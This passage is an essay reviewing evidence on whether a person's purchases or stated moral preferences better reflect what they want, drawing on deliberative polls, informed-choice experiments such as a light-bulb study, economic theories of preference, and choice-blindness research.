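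Most of the change in opinion on taxes came from the discussion itself. On a scale from −1 to 1, people who had just discussed taxes moved 0.31 towards voluntary or state-encouraged sharing and away from local control, while those who had discussed the airport did not move. When the airport group then discussed taxes, it moved by 0.32. On the airport, people who had discussed it moved by 0.17 and the others by 0.09, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Farrar and colleagues suggest that people had already made up their minds about the airport, which the main local newspaper had covered in 74 articles in the previous year, compared with seven on tax sharing. A poll about farming might likewise change views on how farmers house hens more than views on whether eating meat is wrong.

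Deliberation can also bring opposing groups closer together. The 2019 deliberative poll *America in One Room* gathered 523 Americans to discuss national policy. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) combined questions from this poll and three later ones. On average, the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale.

Hewitt and colleagues then used the shifts in these polls as a standard for judging the influence of AI. They had 4,088 people each talk to one of six chatbots, most about policies from the polls and the rest about travel. Conversations about policy moved average opinion in broadly the same directions as the polls had, whereas conversations about travel did not. The chatbots did not narrow the gap between the parties. Hewitt and colleagues interpret the similarity as a sign that the chatbots' influence is broadly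 beneficial. But the same pattern would appear if the chatbots and the polls' briefing materials shared an error by being biased in the same direction.

### How much people change without deliberating

An average can stay the same while many individuals change their minds. In Manchester, average support for the death penalty was 3.80 before the event and 3.79 after it, yet only 58% of participants gave exactly the same answer both times. Some of the others may have reconsidered, and some may simply have answered differently on another day.

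*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much of this movement is due to deliberation. It analyses two online polls about technology policy, held with Meta. The 2022 poll had 6,342 participants in 32 countries, and the 2023 poll had 1,529 in four. Both had large, randomly chosen control groups that answered the surveys but received no briefing.

Goyal and colleagues measured how far each event reshuffled people's opinions relative to one another. For every pair of people, they checked whether the one who agreed more with a proposal beforehand still agreed more afterwards. They summarised the answers with Kendall's τ:

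τ = (pairs that kept their order − pairs that swapped) / all pairs

If nobody changes place, τ is 1, even if everyone's opinion moves up by two points. In the 2022 poll, the median τ was 0.248 for participants, who deliberated, and 0.296 for controls, who only answered the survey twice. That means about 38% of pairs swapped places among participants and about 35% among controls. In 2023 the figures were about 34% and 31%. Participants showed more reshuffling than controls on nearly every question, so deliberation clearly had an effect, but most of the reshuffling would have happened without it.

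Participants' opinions did not consistently converge either. In 2022, the spread of opinion among the controls narrowed slightly on almost every question. Among participants, it narrowed on 43 of the 71 questions but widened on the other 28, which suggests that discussing an issue can help people find out that they disagree.

An automated moderator ran the discussions in these polls. It managed a queue of speakers, gave each up to 45 seconds at a time and let the group vote to move on. Automated moderation makes large control groups and repeated polls more affordable, and participants seem to accept it. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), people with an automated moderator on Stanford's platform rated their discussions about as highly as people with a human one.

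AI can also help people prepare. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to spend seven minutes answering a chatbot's questions about their views, writing about their views alone, or watching an irrelevant video. All of them then discussed a policy in groups of three. The chatbot groups' discussions were 0.31 standard deviations better than the video groups', as scored by the same AI model that ran the chatbot. Opinions in the chatbot groups changed after the reflection, whereas in the other groups they changed after the discussion. Because everyone deliberated, the experiment cannot show how much deliberation changes opinions. But it suggests that studies should survey people between the stages, because otherwise researchers may credit the discussion with changes that people made before it.

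### Why opinions move

A shift is evidence of volition only if people moved because they learned something or thought more clearly. In four of the five policy areas in Manchester, participants who answered all seven factual questions correctly at the end had moved further than those who answered none correctly, by up to about 10% of the scale, and in the same direction as the group as a whole. This fits the idea that learning drove the changes, although well-informed people may differ from others in other ways.

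Sanders did not find the same pattern in the EU-wide poll. People who had learned more did not shift more, and measuring knowledge at the end, as Luskin and colleagues had done, made almost no difference to this result. Sanders also tested whether the shifts came from the kind of people who attend, the quality of the discussions, pressure to agree with one's small group, or the influence of experts, politicians, briefing papers and other participants. These tests produced about as many significant results as would be expected by chance. Sanders concluded that deliberation had changed people's opinions but that the reason remained unknown.

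The evidence on social pressure is mixed. If people in Manchester had been conforming, opinions within each group should have become more alike, but this happened in only 53% of cases. Being in the group with the highest initial support for a policy rather than the one with the lowest moved a person's opinion by only about 4% of the scale.

Goyal and colleagues found a stronger link when they looked at what people said. They used AI models to code 6,232 statements from a 2021 poll of 617 people at US colleges, scoring each from 0 for opposition to 2 for support. When a group's average statement was one point more supportive, its opinion moved 1.6 points further towards the proposal on a ten-point scale. Even among people who had said nothing on the topic, the difference was 1.2 points. The link was stronger in groups that backed up their statements with examples, which suggests that people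 responded to reasons and not only to the group's general mood. However, the study had no control group, and some people may have changed their minds while reading the briefing and then spoken accordingly.

Asking participants why they changed their views would not settle the matter, because they often don't know that they did. In two Finnish citizen forums, on nuclear power and immigration, participants' reports of whether their position had changed matched their survey answers poorly. In the immigration forum, the correlation between reporting a change and having switched sides on the questions was only about 0.2. In both forums, people whose answers had become more extreme were less likely than others to say they had changed. It is therefore only mildly reassuring that participants in another AI-mediated process almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view, as *Can AI mediation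 improve democratic deliberation?* also reports.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that deliberation respects people's autonomy because they change their minds mainly by recognising reasons they endorse. But someone who is unaware of a change can hardly have decided on it. They may still have absorbed good reasons and forgotten their original view, as people do when they learn a subject gradually. A researcher could check by showing participants their answers from before and after deliberation and asking which one they stand by, much as Nielsen and Rehbeck did with gambles.

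### Whether deliberation favours moral answers

Sanders suggests that the organisers may have influenced the result. Liberal-minded academics usually run these events, and their outlook may affect participants even when the organisers try to be neutral. In the EU-wide poll, people became more favourable to immigration, greener and more attached to Europe, although the European Union was not one of the two topics.

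Critics on both sides of politics have accused organisers of bias. *Is Deliberation Neutral?* (Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger, 2010) recounts that Richard Posner suspected deliberative democrats of wanting to change political outcomes, while the progressive economist Dean Baker dismissed a series of public forums on the US budget as propaganda. To look for a consistent tilt, Gastil and colleagues took 65 survey statements on which opinion had changed significantly in deliberative polls in several countries. Coders who did not know the hypotheses rated the values each statement expressed, and the researchers then tested whether support had risen more for statements that expressed a particular value.

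Opinion shifts showed no tilt towards liberal or conservative statements (correlation 0.02). They showed a modest tilt towards cosmopolitan statements, which favour cooperation across borders (0.21), and weaker signs of one towards egalitarian (0.17) and collectivist (0.11) statements. Only the cosmopolitan tilt was significant at the usual 5% level, and only on a one-tailed test. The correlations were much stronger among the 25 statements about matters of fact, at 0.43 for cosmopolitan and 0.53 for collectivist statements. The sample left out every question on which opinion had stayed the same, so it can show which way opinions go when they move, but not how often they move.

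Even a small shift towards considering other people matters when comparing behaviour with stated preferences. Suppose shoppers leave a deliberative poll on farming wanting more higher-welfare chicken. Farrar and colleagues describe two ways deliberation might change opinions, with opposite implications here. People may connect their opinions more accurately to values they already have. In that case, the shoppers always cared about hens and have now learned how hens live, so the poll has uncovered their volition and the moral survey was right. Or people may give their values different weights, perhaps by thinking more about the public interest, in which case the poll may have created the preference it recorded.

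The setting could also produce the tilt without changing what people want. Participants have to give reasons that strangers will accept, and "I like cheap chicken" is a weak argument in a debate about cruelty, however much the speaker wants cheap chicken. Gastil and colleagues add that talk of the common good may still be fresh in people's minds when they fill in the final survey. Moral surveys draw attention to the same considerations and encourage the same respectable answers, so the final survey and the moral survey would share an error that purchases do not have.

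The briefing can have a similar effect. A booklet with photographs of battery cages and one about food prices for poor families could both be accurate and still move shoppers in opposite directions. Somebody has to decide which considerations a balanced briefing should include, and that decision is partly moral. The strong links for factual statements are consistent with either honest learning or a slanted choice of facts.

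Defenders can point out that the shifts do not all go one way. The people in Manchester became less keen on prison, but they supported the death penalty as much as before and wanted firmer discipline in schools. An earlier EU-wide poll on Turkish membership did not make people more favourable to the European Union. Luskin and colleagues also cite eight American polls on electricity that had different participants and speakers but broadly the same results. A few persuasive individuals are therefore unlikely to have caused the shifts. However, electric utilities sponsored all eight polls, so they could all share a slant.

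Hewitt and colleagues argue more generally that people can accept a fair procedure without agreeing in advance on where it should lead. Gastil and colleagues do not regret a cosmopolitan tilt, because broadening people's outlook is one of the aims of deliberation. These are good reasons to use deliberation for public decisions, where citizens owe one another some justification, but weaker reasons to use it to judge what a shopper wants, because a person's volition may include selfish wants that they would never defend in public.

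Sanders proposes running events that are identical except for a deliberately different ethos. For example, shoppers could be randomly assigned to an event hosted by an animal-welfare group or one hosted by a farmers' association. If both events moved people towards the same signal, host bias would be a poor explanation. Having participants privately place real orders with their own money some weeks later would show whether the shift depended on having an audience.

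### From a group's shift to one person's volition

A poll that passed these checks would still describe only the group. If 200 shoppers move two points towards their moral answers and 100 move one point towards what they had bought, the average shift is one point towards the moral answers, even though a third of the shoppers moved the other way. Each person's shift is unreliable on its own, because so many people change their answers without deliberating. A researcher would have to question each shopper several times both before and after the event to tell a lasting change from an unstable answer.

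A developer also can't easily predict how someone who didn't take part in a deliberative poll would have changed their mind. In Manchester, characteristics such as age, sex, education and class explained almost none of the differences in how people's opinions changed. A deliberative poll could justify a default, such as giving people's stated moral preferences more weight than their purchases when the two conflict, but an app that shops for one person would still have to let that person override the default.

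## Choice under informed conditions as the test

A deliberative poll collects opinions, which people can give without spending any money. A researcher could instead explain to a shopper how both kinds of farm operate, check that they have understood, and let them buy a pack of chicken with their own money. Behaviour was the better guide to what the shopper wants if the purchase matches their old receipts, and the stated preference was the better guide if it matches their answers to the moral survey.

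This test addresses the main objection to each signal. Past purchases may reflect ignorance, which the briefing should remove. Survey answers may be insincere because they cost nothing to give, but a shopper who has to pay has a reason to be serious. The result can also support either signal. A shopper may learn how the hens live and stop buying the cheap pack, or learn that the label on the expensive pack promises only a slightly larger cage and stop wanting that one.

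### What a fully informed person would want

Philosophers developed this idea as an account of rational desire and of a person's good. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. He called a desire rational if it would survive this process. Suppose someone refuses to eat lentils because of one bad school dinner. The aversion is irrational in Brandt's sense if it would disappear once they had thought often enough about how unusual that dinner was. Brandt counted only facts available from the science and public evidence of the person's time.

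In 1986, Peter Railton argued instead that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of them would want *their actual self* to want. In one of his examples, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, without realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. The change matters because information can alter a person's tastes. Someone who knew everything about wine might want an expensive bottle for themselves but advise their actual self, who can't taste the difference, to save the money. Shoppers who hear a briefing in an experiment then choose for their informed selves, so their choices are closer to Brandt's test than to Railton's.

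David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) argued that no single standpoint could hold all the relevant information. Sobel claims that comparing two lives properly requires knowing what each is like from the inside, but some lives depend on ignorance of the alternatives. Someone who has tried everything modern society offers can't find out how it feels to be an Amish person who has never known anything else. A defender of the test might imagine the person living each life in turn, forgetting each one before the next, and recovering all the memories at the end. Sobel doubts that anyone could hold all those memories at once and still judge each life as it had felt.

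Rosati adds that it takes a particular character to appreciate a particular life. A cautious person may be unable to feel the appeal of danger, and someone who could feel the appeal of every life might have no settled character from which to judge them. Even if such a person could exist, the actual person could ask why that idealized person's opinion should count as their own.

Railton's version offers a partial reply, because the adviser doesn't have to share the actual person's tastes. But the adviser still has to understand every option, and Sobel worries that they might see an ordinary, ignorant life as we see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead. A more modest reply requires only the facts that bear on the choice. A shopper comparing two packs of chicken doesn't need to know what Amish life is like. This works well for groceries, but it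 works poorly for decisions such as whether to have a child, because no briefing can convey the experience. Defenders can also give up the single standpoint. If several differently informed versions of a person would all make the same choice, it doesn't matter that nobody could be all of them at once. If they would choose differently, the person may have no clear volition.

### Revealed and normative preferences

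Economists usually ask for less than full information and try to rule out particular mistakes. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguish revealed preferences, which would explain a person's actions, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. "Interests" is closer to welfare than to volition, but volition also excludes most of the errors that separate the two kinds of preference, such as inattention and misinformation. The paper describes five signs that the two may differ. Most of its evidence comes from saving and borrowing, but each sign has an equivalent in supermarket shopping.

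| Warning sign | Evidence from household finance | Equivalent for the shopper |
|---|---|---|
| Passive choice | At four firms, 25–43% of new staff had joined the savings plan after six months if they had to opt in, and 86–96% if they had to opt out | An online order that repeats every week |
| Complexity | Enrolment was 1.5–2 percentage points lower for every ten extra funds on offer | Several competing welfare labels |
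| Limited personal experience | New credit-card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones | Never having seen a poultry farm |
| Third-party marketing | Some investors pay far higher fees than others for nearly identical index funds | Green fields on the packet |
| Choices over time | Many workers at one firm planned to save more within two months, but almost none did | Planning to buy better chicken next week |

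Most purchases of cheap chicken would show several of these signs. The signs are a reason to doubt that the purchases reflect what the shopper wants, but we can't tell from them what the shopper would have bought otherwise.

The last sign is not conclusive, because people can reverse a choice without misunderstanding anything. Suppose an investment lowers a person's utility by 4 when they make it and raises it by 6 one period later, and they give half weight to anything that isn't immediate. Well in advance, the investment is worth −2 + 3 = 1, so they plan to make it. When the time comes, the loss is immediate, the investment is worth −4 + 3 = −1, and they refuse. A shopper could intend to pay more for better chicken next week and change their mind at the shelf for the same reason. Giving them more facts about hens would not show which of the two choices they really want.

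Beshears and colleagues then describe six ways to estimate normative preferences. Researchers can

- build a statistical model of behaviour that includes people's mistakes, and state which of the motives it estimates should count;
- remove the default, so that everyone has to make an active decision;
- give more weight to choices people make after long experience;
- average over many people, if their errors are likely to cancel out;
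- ask people what they want;
- give more weight to people with relevant training, and to disinterested experts.

They regard these methods as complementary and none as ideal. A study that compares behaviour with stated preferences can't use all six as its criterion, though, because one of them, asking people what they want, would count stated preferences twice.

Years of training are a good sign of expertise, but a small dose of information often doesn't change what people choose. In one study, a two-page survey explained to workers how they would benefit from their employer's matching contributions to their savings. Those who had not joined the plan still didn't enrol, although they were giving up free money. So if a shopper reads a leaflet about hens and buys the same pack as before, the leaflet may have failed to inform them.

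### Discarding choices made under misunderstanding

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, turn the idea into a formal procedure that takes no position on whether people have true preferences beneath their mistakes. They describe each choice by two things, the options and the circumstances. Circumstances include the time of the choice, the default and the way someone presents the options. These can affect what a person picks, but they are not part of what the person gets. One option then ranks above another on a simple condition:

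x P* y if the person never chooses y when x is available

If the person picks x in some circumstances and y in others, the procedure ranks neither above the other. The analyst can reduce this ambiguity by discarding choices in which the person was wrong about the options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know the traffic comes from the right, but nobody would infer that they want to be hit by a car. Bernheim and Rangel call a choice a mistake if the person made it under such a misunderstanding and it conflicts with their choices in other conditions. Evidence of the misunderstanding can come from a source other than the choices, such as a short test of what the person knew.

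Suppose a shopper takes the factory-farmed pack when the labels are confusing and the higher-welfare pack when the labels are clear. An analyst who discards the choice made with confusing labels can rank the higher-welfare pack above the other. But suppose the shopper also takes the factory-farmed pack when tired after work, even though the labels are clear. The two choices made with clear labels still conflict, and the analyst can't discard either as a misunderstanding because the shopper understood the options both times.

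Asking the shopper which of these choices should count doesn't settle the question, because, as Bernheim and Rangel argue, the answer would be just another choice, made in circumstances of its own. A shopper asked on a quiet Sunday morning may endorse the choice they make when calm, but whether to trust calm choices over tired ones was the original question.

### An experiment with light bulbs

Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, applied this procedure to compact fluorescent light bulbs. These bulbs used a quarter of the electricity of traditional ones and saved about $5 each per year, but in 2010 Americans had put them in only 28% of the sockets that could take them. People might have disliked the bulbs, or might not have known how much money they would save.

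The main experiment had 1,533 participants from a nationally representative panel. Each had $10 to spend and chose 15 times, at different prices, between one fluorescent bulb and a pack of four traditional ones. The treatment group then learned that eight years of light would cost $56 with traditional bulbs and $16 with a fluorescent one, and answered a quiz question about the difference. The control group read unrelated facts about the bulb market. Everyone then made 15 more choices. Allcott and Taubinsky picked one of the 30 choices at random, sent the participant those bulbs and deducted the price from the $10.

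When both packages cost the same, 77% of the treatment group chose the fluorescent bulb, 12 percentage points more than in the control group. The information raised the amount people would pay for it, relative to the traditional bulbs, by an average of $2.30. Allcott and Taubinsky discarded the uninformed choices as suspect and used the informed ones to judge two policies.

A $1 subsidy, for example, would lead people to switch from traditional to fluorescent bulbs in 12.6% of purchases. Before the briefing, these buyers preferred the traditional bulbs by about $0.50 on average, but it raised the value they put on the fluorescent bulb by $2.11. Switching therefore leaves them $1.61 better off on average, a gain of about $0.20 per package across the market (0.126 × 1.61). By the same reasoning, the best subsidy was about $3.

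A ban on traditional bulbs would cause a net loss of $0.44 per package, because it would also affect people who strongly preferred them. In 4.3% of cases, people chose the traditional bulbs at every price offered, so their choices weren't enough to measure how strong their preference was. Allcott and Taubinsky therefore relied on a stated preference, asking such people a hypothetical question and using a figure of $15. Their conclusion doesn't depend on that figure, because the ban would still cause a net loss of about $0.22 per package if the figure were $10, the lowest consistent with those choices, and everything else were unchanged.

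The calculation assumes that the briefing corrected mistakes and did nothing else, which Allcott and Taubinsky call only an approximation. Some participants could have bought the fluorescent bulb to please the researchers. To check, the team also told part of the treatment group about the bulb's drawbacks, including its mercury and slow warm-up. These participants responded about as strongly as the others, which makes it less likely that people were trying to please the researchers.

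It is less clear that people absorbed the facts. In a later survey, only about 30% of the treatment group gave roughly the right figure for the electricity savings, and the briefing had a 34% larger effect on those who did. In a second experiment in the shops of a large home-improvement retailer, information had no significant effect on what people bought. Shoppers may already have had other information, or may have paid less attention than people at home with a quiz to answer.

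A researcher could adapt the design to chicken and test whether second-round choices were closer to first-round choices or to answers on the moral survey. Behaviour would start with an advantage, because people who learn nothing useful mostly repeat their choices. In the control group, about 90% of participants changed the amount they would pay by no more than $2 between rounds. The repetition did not seem to come from a wish to look consistent, because treatment participants who skipped the first round made much the same choices as those who had completed it.

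### Three ways to detect a poor choice

A researcher has to recognise poor choices before discarding them. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) tested three ways to recognise such choices in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They call a choice improvable if someone with the same information and aims but perfect reasoning would have chosen differently.

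In one type of task, participants chose between a certain sum and a gamble. They might be offered a 50% chance of $30, worth $15 on average, or a certain payment of either $14 or $16. The certain sum was higher than the gamble's average value in half of these choices and lower in the other half, so people who cared only about averages would take it half the time. Participants took it about three-quarters of the time. They became less cautious when the researchers cut the chances of winning in both options to a fifth, a reversal that violates expected utility theory. Economists disagree about whether these patterns are mistakes or real preferences.

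Participants also faced tasks with the same arithmetic but no risk, such as choosing between $16 and "0.5 × $30", both certain. These tasks have a right answer, so the researchers could see who made a mistake.

| Method | What it found | What it implies about caution |
|---|---|---|
| Checking understanding | People took the certain sum in 75% of choices they had described correctly and 67% of those they had not | Caution is not a mistake |
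| Asking for confidence | People took the certain sum in 43% of choices with confidence below 50 out of 100, and 78% of the rest | A *lack* of caution is a mistake |
| Matching error patterns | People favoured the equivalent option in 64% of the risk-free tasks, where doing so more than half the time was an error | Caution is a mistake |

The researchers checked understanding by having participants fill in a table of the chances and payments for each option. This worked fairly well in the risk-free tasks, where people who completed the tables correctly chose the larger amount 97% of the time, compared with 65% for the others. But the check missed about a quarter of the known mistakes. Some people seem to have done the calculation correctly, doubted their answer and taken the option that needed no calculation. The check probably misses more mistakes when the choice involves risk, since that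 is harder than picking the larger of two amounts. The apparent finding that caution is not a mistake is therefore uncertain too.

Low confidence ratings usually did not indicate that people thought they might have made a mistake. In a follow-up with 600 people, the researchers asked participants why they had been less than fully confident. For risky choices, the most important reason suggested a possible mistake, such as misunderstanding the options, in only 22% of cases. In 87% of cases, the most important reason did not suggest a mistake; for example, some people were nearly indifferent between the options. These figures overlap because some people rated several reasons as equally important. In half of all cases, people were unsure because the gamble they had chosen might not pay off. A more precise question about confidence produced a similar pattern.

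Beshears and colleagues suggested trusting people's choices more when people are confident in them. Bernheim and colleagues reply that confidence is a poor sign of a good choice, because people often hold false beliefs confidently. Low confidence would be an especially misleading sign of a bad choice in moral cases. A shopper torn between helping the hens and saving money may feel unsure because they understand what is at stake, and discarding their choice would exclude the kind of person the study is about.

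Matching error patterns is the most indirect method. If people show the same pattern in another task where it is clearly wrong, the analyst concludes that it is wrong in the original task too. For instance, a researcher might notice that shoppers ignore the small print about hens, then find that they also ignore small print about weight and so pay more for less meat.

The match in the gambling experiments arose mostly because some participants mistook risk-free tasks for gambles. In 12% of the risk-free tasks for which participants filled in tables, their entries showed they thought the payment was uncertain. They chose the supposedly safe option in 71% of those tasks but only 53% of the rest, close to the 50% that correct answers would produce. In a separate experiment that used the same display for both types of task, a reminder that nothing was at risk also brought the figure to 53%, while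 people remained just as cautious about real gambles. The match is therefore no evidence that caution about real gambles is a mistake.

All three methods missed mistakes or flagged choices for the wrong reasons. Checking understanding is the most defensible, because there is clear reason to doubt a person's choice if they misdescribe their options. But passing the check does not show that the choice was good.

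### Mistaken facts and mistaken aims

Bernheim and colleagues distinguish three ways a decision can go wrong. People can misunderstand their options, fail to pick the best one by their own standards, or judge the options by standards that don't match their true aims. A researcher can ask a few questions to show that someone has misunderstood their options. It is much less clear what evidence could show that someone who understood their options and reasoned well should have wanted something else.

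A researcher might claim that people drink too many sugary drinks because they give too little weight to their health. The researcher could support this by showing that people forget about their health, underestimate the risks or don't realise what diabetes is like to live with. But these are all misunderstandings of the consequences. If someone fully understands the consequences and still thinks the drinks are worth it, the researcher can't prove them wrong by giving them more facts.

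Many conflicts between what people say about factory farming and what they buy do not come from factual mistakes. A shopper who believes that caged hens live on grass is mistaken, and a briefing can correct that. Another shopper may know exactly how the hens live, call it wrong, and buy the cheap pack anyway. Perhaps they give the hens too little weight when they shop, or perhaps they give them too much when they answer surveys. Either way, there is no factual error to correct, so a test based on informed choice treats the purchase as what the shopper wants. This result follows from using choice as the criterion and is not evidence that the purchase better reflects what the shopper wants.

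The bias becomes clear if the researcher treats purchases and survey answers alike. Shoppers could repeat the moral survey after the same briefing they received before their purchase. If their answers still conflict with their purchases, both meet the same standard of informed choice. Favouring the purchases then requires a further normative assumption, such as that what people pay for shows what they really want.

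Brandt might reply that the shopper knows about the cages but has not imagined them vividly enough. That may be true, but a vivid film, like the briefing booklet in a deliberative poll, could move the shopper in either direction depending on which accurate facts it includes. Researchers can at least tell correction from persuasion by recording which beliefs changed. If a shopper switches packs after learning that they had misread a label, ignorance probably explains the old purchase. If they switch after watching a film but their factual beliefs stay the same, the film may have revealed what they wanted or changed it.

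### When attitude and behaviour disagree in medicine

Medical researchers have tried to measure informed choice directly. Marteau, Dormandy and Michie (2001), in *A measure of informed choice*, define it as a choice based on relevant knowledge, consistent with the person's values and carried out in practice. Their measure combines eight questions about knowledge, four about attitudes, and a record of whether the person had the medical test on offer. A woman makes an informed choice about a screening test in pregnancy if she understands the test and either favours having it and has it, or is against having it and doesn't have it.

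This measure is a sensible way to judge how well a clinic supports its patients, but it can't decide between behaviour and stated preferences. Suppose 100 shoppers all understand how the farms operate, and 60 buy the pack that fits their attitude while 40 do not. The measure counts the 60 as having made an informed choice, but their attitudes and purchases agree, so they provide no evidence about which better tracks what they want. The question matters for the other 40, but the measure only classes their choices as not informed, without showing whether the attitude or the purchase was misleading. Likewise, a woman who favours a test but doesn't have it might have given a polite answer on the questionnaire or been unable to get to the clinic.

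The agreement may also be less meaningful than it looks. *Does an educational video for aneuploidy screening improve informed choice* reports a randomised trial in which pregnant women filled in the questionnaire at the end of their clinic visit. Someone who has just decided on a test has a motive to think well of it, so some attitudes may have resulted from the decision rather than led to it. The Norwegian version of the measure, described in *Translation and adaptation of the multidimensional measure of informed choice*, divides attitudes into positive, neutral and negative, and leaves out of the calculation neutral people, who may have the least settled preferences.

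Researchers don't agree on what "informed" should mean. *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* (Sprosen, Re and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 systematic reviews and found no consensus on how to define or measure informed choice. Patients also differ in what they want to know. In one surgical trial, 88% wanted to hear about the short-term effects on their activities, but only 62% wanted the technical details. In a British study of leaflets about breast screening, experts favoured detailed statistics and participants favoured simple explanations. This disagreement about medical information suggests that people are also unlikely to agree on which facts about hens are relevant.

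A researcher could still use similar knowledge questions to check that shoppers had understood a briefing, without requiring their attitudes and behaviour to agree.

### Circularity and workability

Using informed choice to test Yudkowsky's account of volition is circular, because the first condition in that account is that the person "knew more". A study can use informed choice to specify what volition means, but not to prove that the specification is right.

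The test also has a same-source bias towards behaviour, because an informed purchase is itself behaviour. Habit, tiredness and a weakness for low prices can affect it as much as they affected earlier purchases. Asking people to reflect in words, by contrast, tends to favour stated preferences. A result that goes against a criterion's bias is therefore stronger evidence than one that goes with it. If informed shoppers spending their own money move towards their survey answers, that is good evidence for the survey, but if they keep buying what they bought before, that is much weaker evidence for behaviour.

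This is one of the easier criteria to use. The light-bulb experiment took minutes per person, used real money and had a randomly assigned control group. A study of chicken purchases would need all of these, along with a briefing that both farmers and animal campaigners accept as accurate and questions to check that shoppers understood it. It would work well where shoppers' stated preferences and purchases conflict because of a mistake about labels, prices or farming methods. Where shoppers know the facts and still say one thing and buy another, it can measure how many do so, but it can't determine whether their statements or their purchases are closer to what they want.

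## The view that there is no settled volition to track

Regret, reflection, deliberation and informed choice could all fail as measures of what a shopper wants, because the shopper may have no settled volition. Yudkowsky allows for this when he calls some wants a "muddle". Sceptics in economics, psychology and philosophy think such cases may be common. If a particular shopper has no settled volition, the question of whether receipts or survey responses better track what that shopper wants has no answer.

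### The inner rational agent

When people choose inconsistently, economists often try to work out what they would have chosen without their errors. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this assumes each person contains a perfectly rational agent with complete and consistent preferences, and that limited attention, memory and self-control distort its choices. They say economists have not explained how this agent reasons, or why its preferences would be consistent. Yudkowsky's account of volition also removes errors to find what a person wants, so the objection applies to it too.

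One example is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who owned the mug and could sell it back wanted $7.12. The gap looks irrational, because both groups had the same choice between leaving with a mug and leaving with money. But it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Infante and colleagues use a thought experiment to argue that better reasoning might not give a person a settled preference. Joe picks cake or fruit according to which is at the front of a cafeteria counter. An imagined SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings, along with Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and all the published information in the world. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. Unless reason dictates how to weigh health against pleasure,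 he may still judge neither option better overall and, like Joe, feel inclined to take whichever is at the front. Doing so breaks no rule of sound reasoning. If some rule did require a fixed preference, he could adopt one arbitrarily, but that wouldn't mean Joe had it all along.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plain mistakes. When energy companies sell the same electricity under complicated tariffs, customers who overpay have made a mistake, because everyone would rather pay less. A shopper who misreads a label makes a similar mistake. The objection is stronger when people have to weigh unlike things, such as money and the suffering of hens.

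In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2023) replies that economists can correct people's preferences without assuming an inner agent. They can appeal to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how the person reasons. The corrected preferences would then be a standard for the person to meet and wouldn't need to exist already.

Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, agrees that the inner agent is unnecessary and grants that people ought to have precise, consistent preferences. But a duty to have some precise preference doesn't determine which one. Suppose someone wants a flat with tasteful fixtures. Replacing one ornate golden door handle can't make a tacky flat tasteful, but replacing enough fixtures can, so there is no exact point at which the person gets what they want. "Cruel" is vague in the same way. A shopper who wants to avoid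 cruelty may have no exact view about how much space a hen needs, and thinking clearly need not give them one.

### Preferences that the question helps to make

Psychologists who study "constructed preference" argue that people often form a preference when asked for one. Kanwal and Tran (2026) summarise this research in *Constructive Alignment*. People's preferences can depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. They favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even if the odds are identical. Choosing can also change what people want, because they often come to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less.

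Choosing a product in a shop and answering a moral survey might therefore each help create the preference they seem to reveal, and there may have been no earlier preference for a better test to find.

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) found striking evidence that moral opinions are this flexible. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. About half rated general principles, and the rest rated issues in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should monitor email to fight crime. Participants then turned back to the first page, read some of their answers aloud and explained them.

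A lightly glued slip of paper had come off the page and reversed the meaning of two statements the participant had already rated. "Forbidden" might now read "permitted", while the rating stayed the same. People who had opposed email surveillance a few minutes earlier now saw their own mark in favour of it.

Participants noticed 47% of the reversals, including some they mentioned only when asked afterwards. 69% of participants accepted at least one of their two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of their original answers. The accepted reversals had moved answers by 4.4 points on average, so they were not limited to questions on which participants were almost neutral. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing the reversals.

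Some participants may have been too polite to object, especially as the experimenter read the altered opinion back to them as a question. Hall and colleagues tried to make objecting easy. They set no time limit, and anyone who noticed could claim to have misread the question. Those who had accepted the changes also seemed surprised when they learned about the trick. It is harder to rule out that people trusted a written record over their memory. Someone who does that may have had a real opinion and lost track of it.

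A false record can also affect people's later preferences. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that people in such experiments sometimes come to like the swapped-in option more within seconds. The Choice Blindness Lab at Lund University also reports that false feedback about past choices changes later preferences. This is a problem for any study that shows shoppers their receipts and survey answers and asks which they stand by. If they would defend whatever record they saw, their endorsement is weak evidence of what they wanted before they saw it.

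### Different routes to different selves

Even when a person isn't tricked and answers carefully, there may be several equally good ways to idealise them. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This version wants to fill the world with incomprehensible patterns of light, and says that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The ordinary Carlsmith can't tell whether his idealised self has discovered something precious or has become alien to him.

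Carlsmith also describes a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist might call the book brainwashing before reading it and a revelation afterwards. To decide whether the idealised altruist should read it, we need a way to choose between methods of idealisation.

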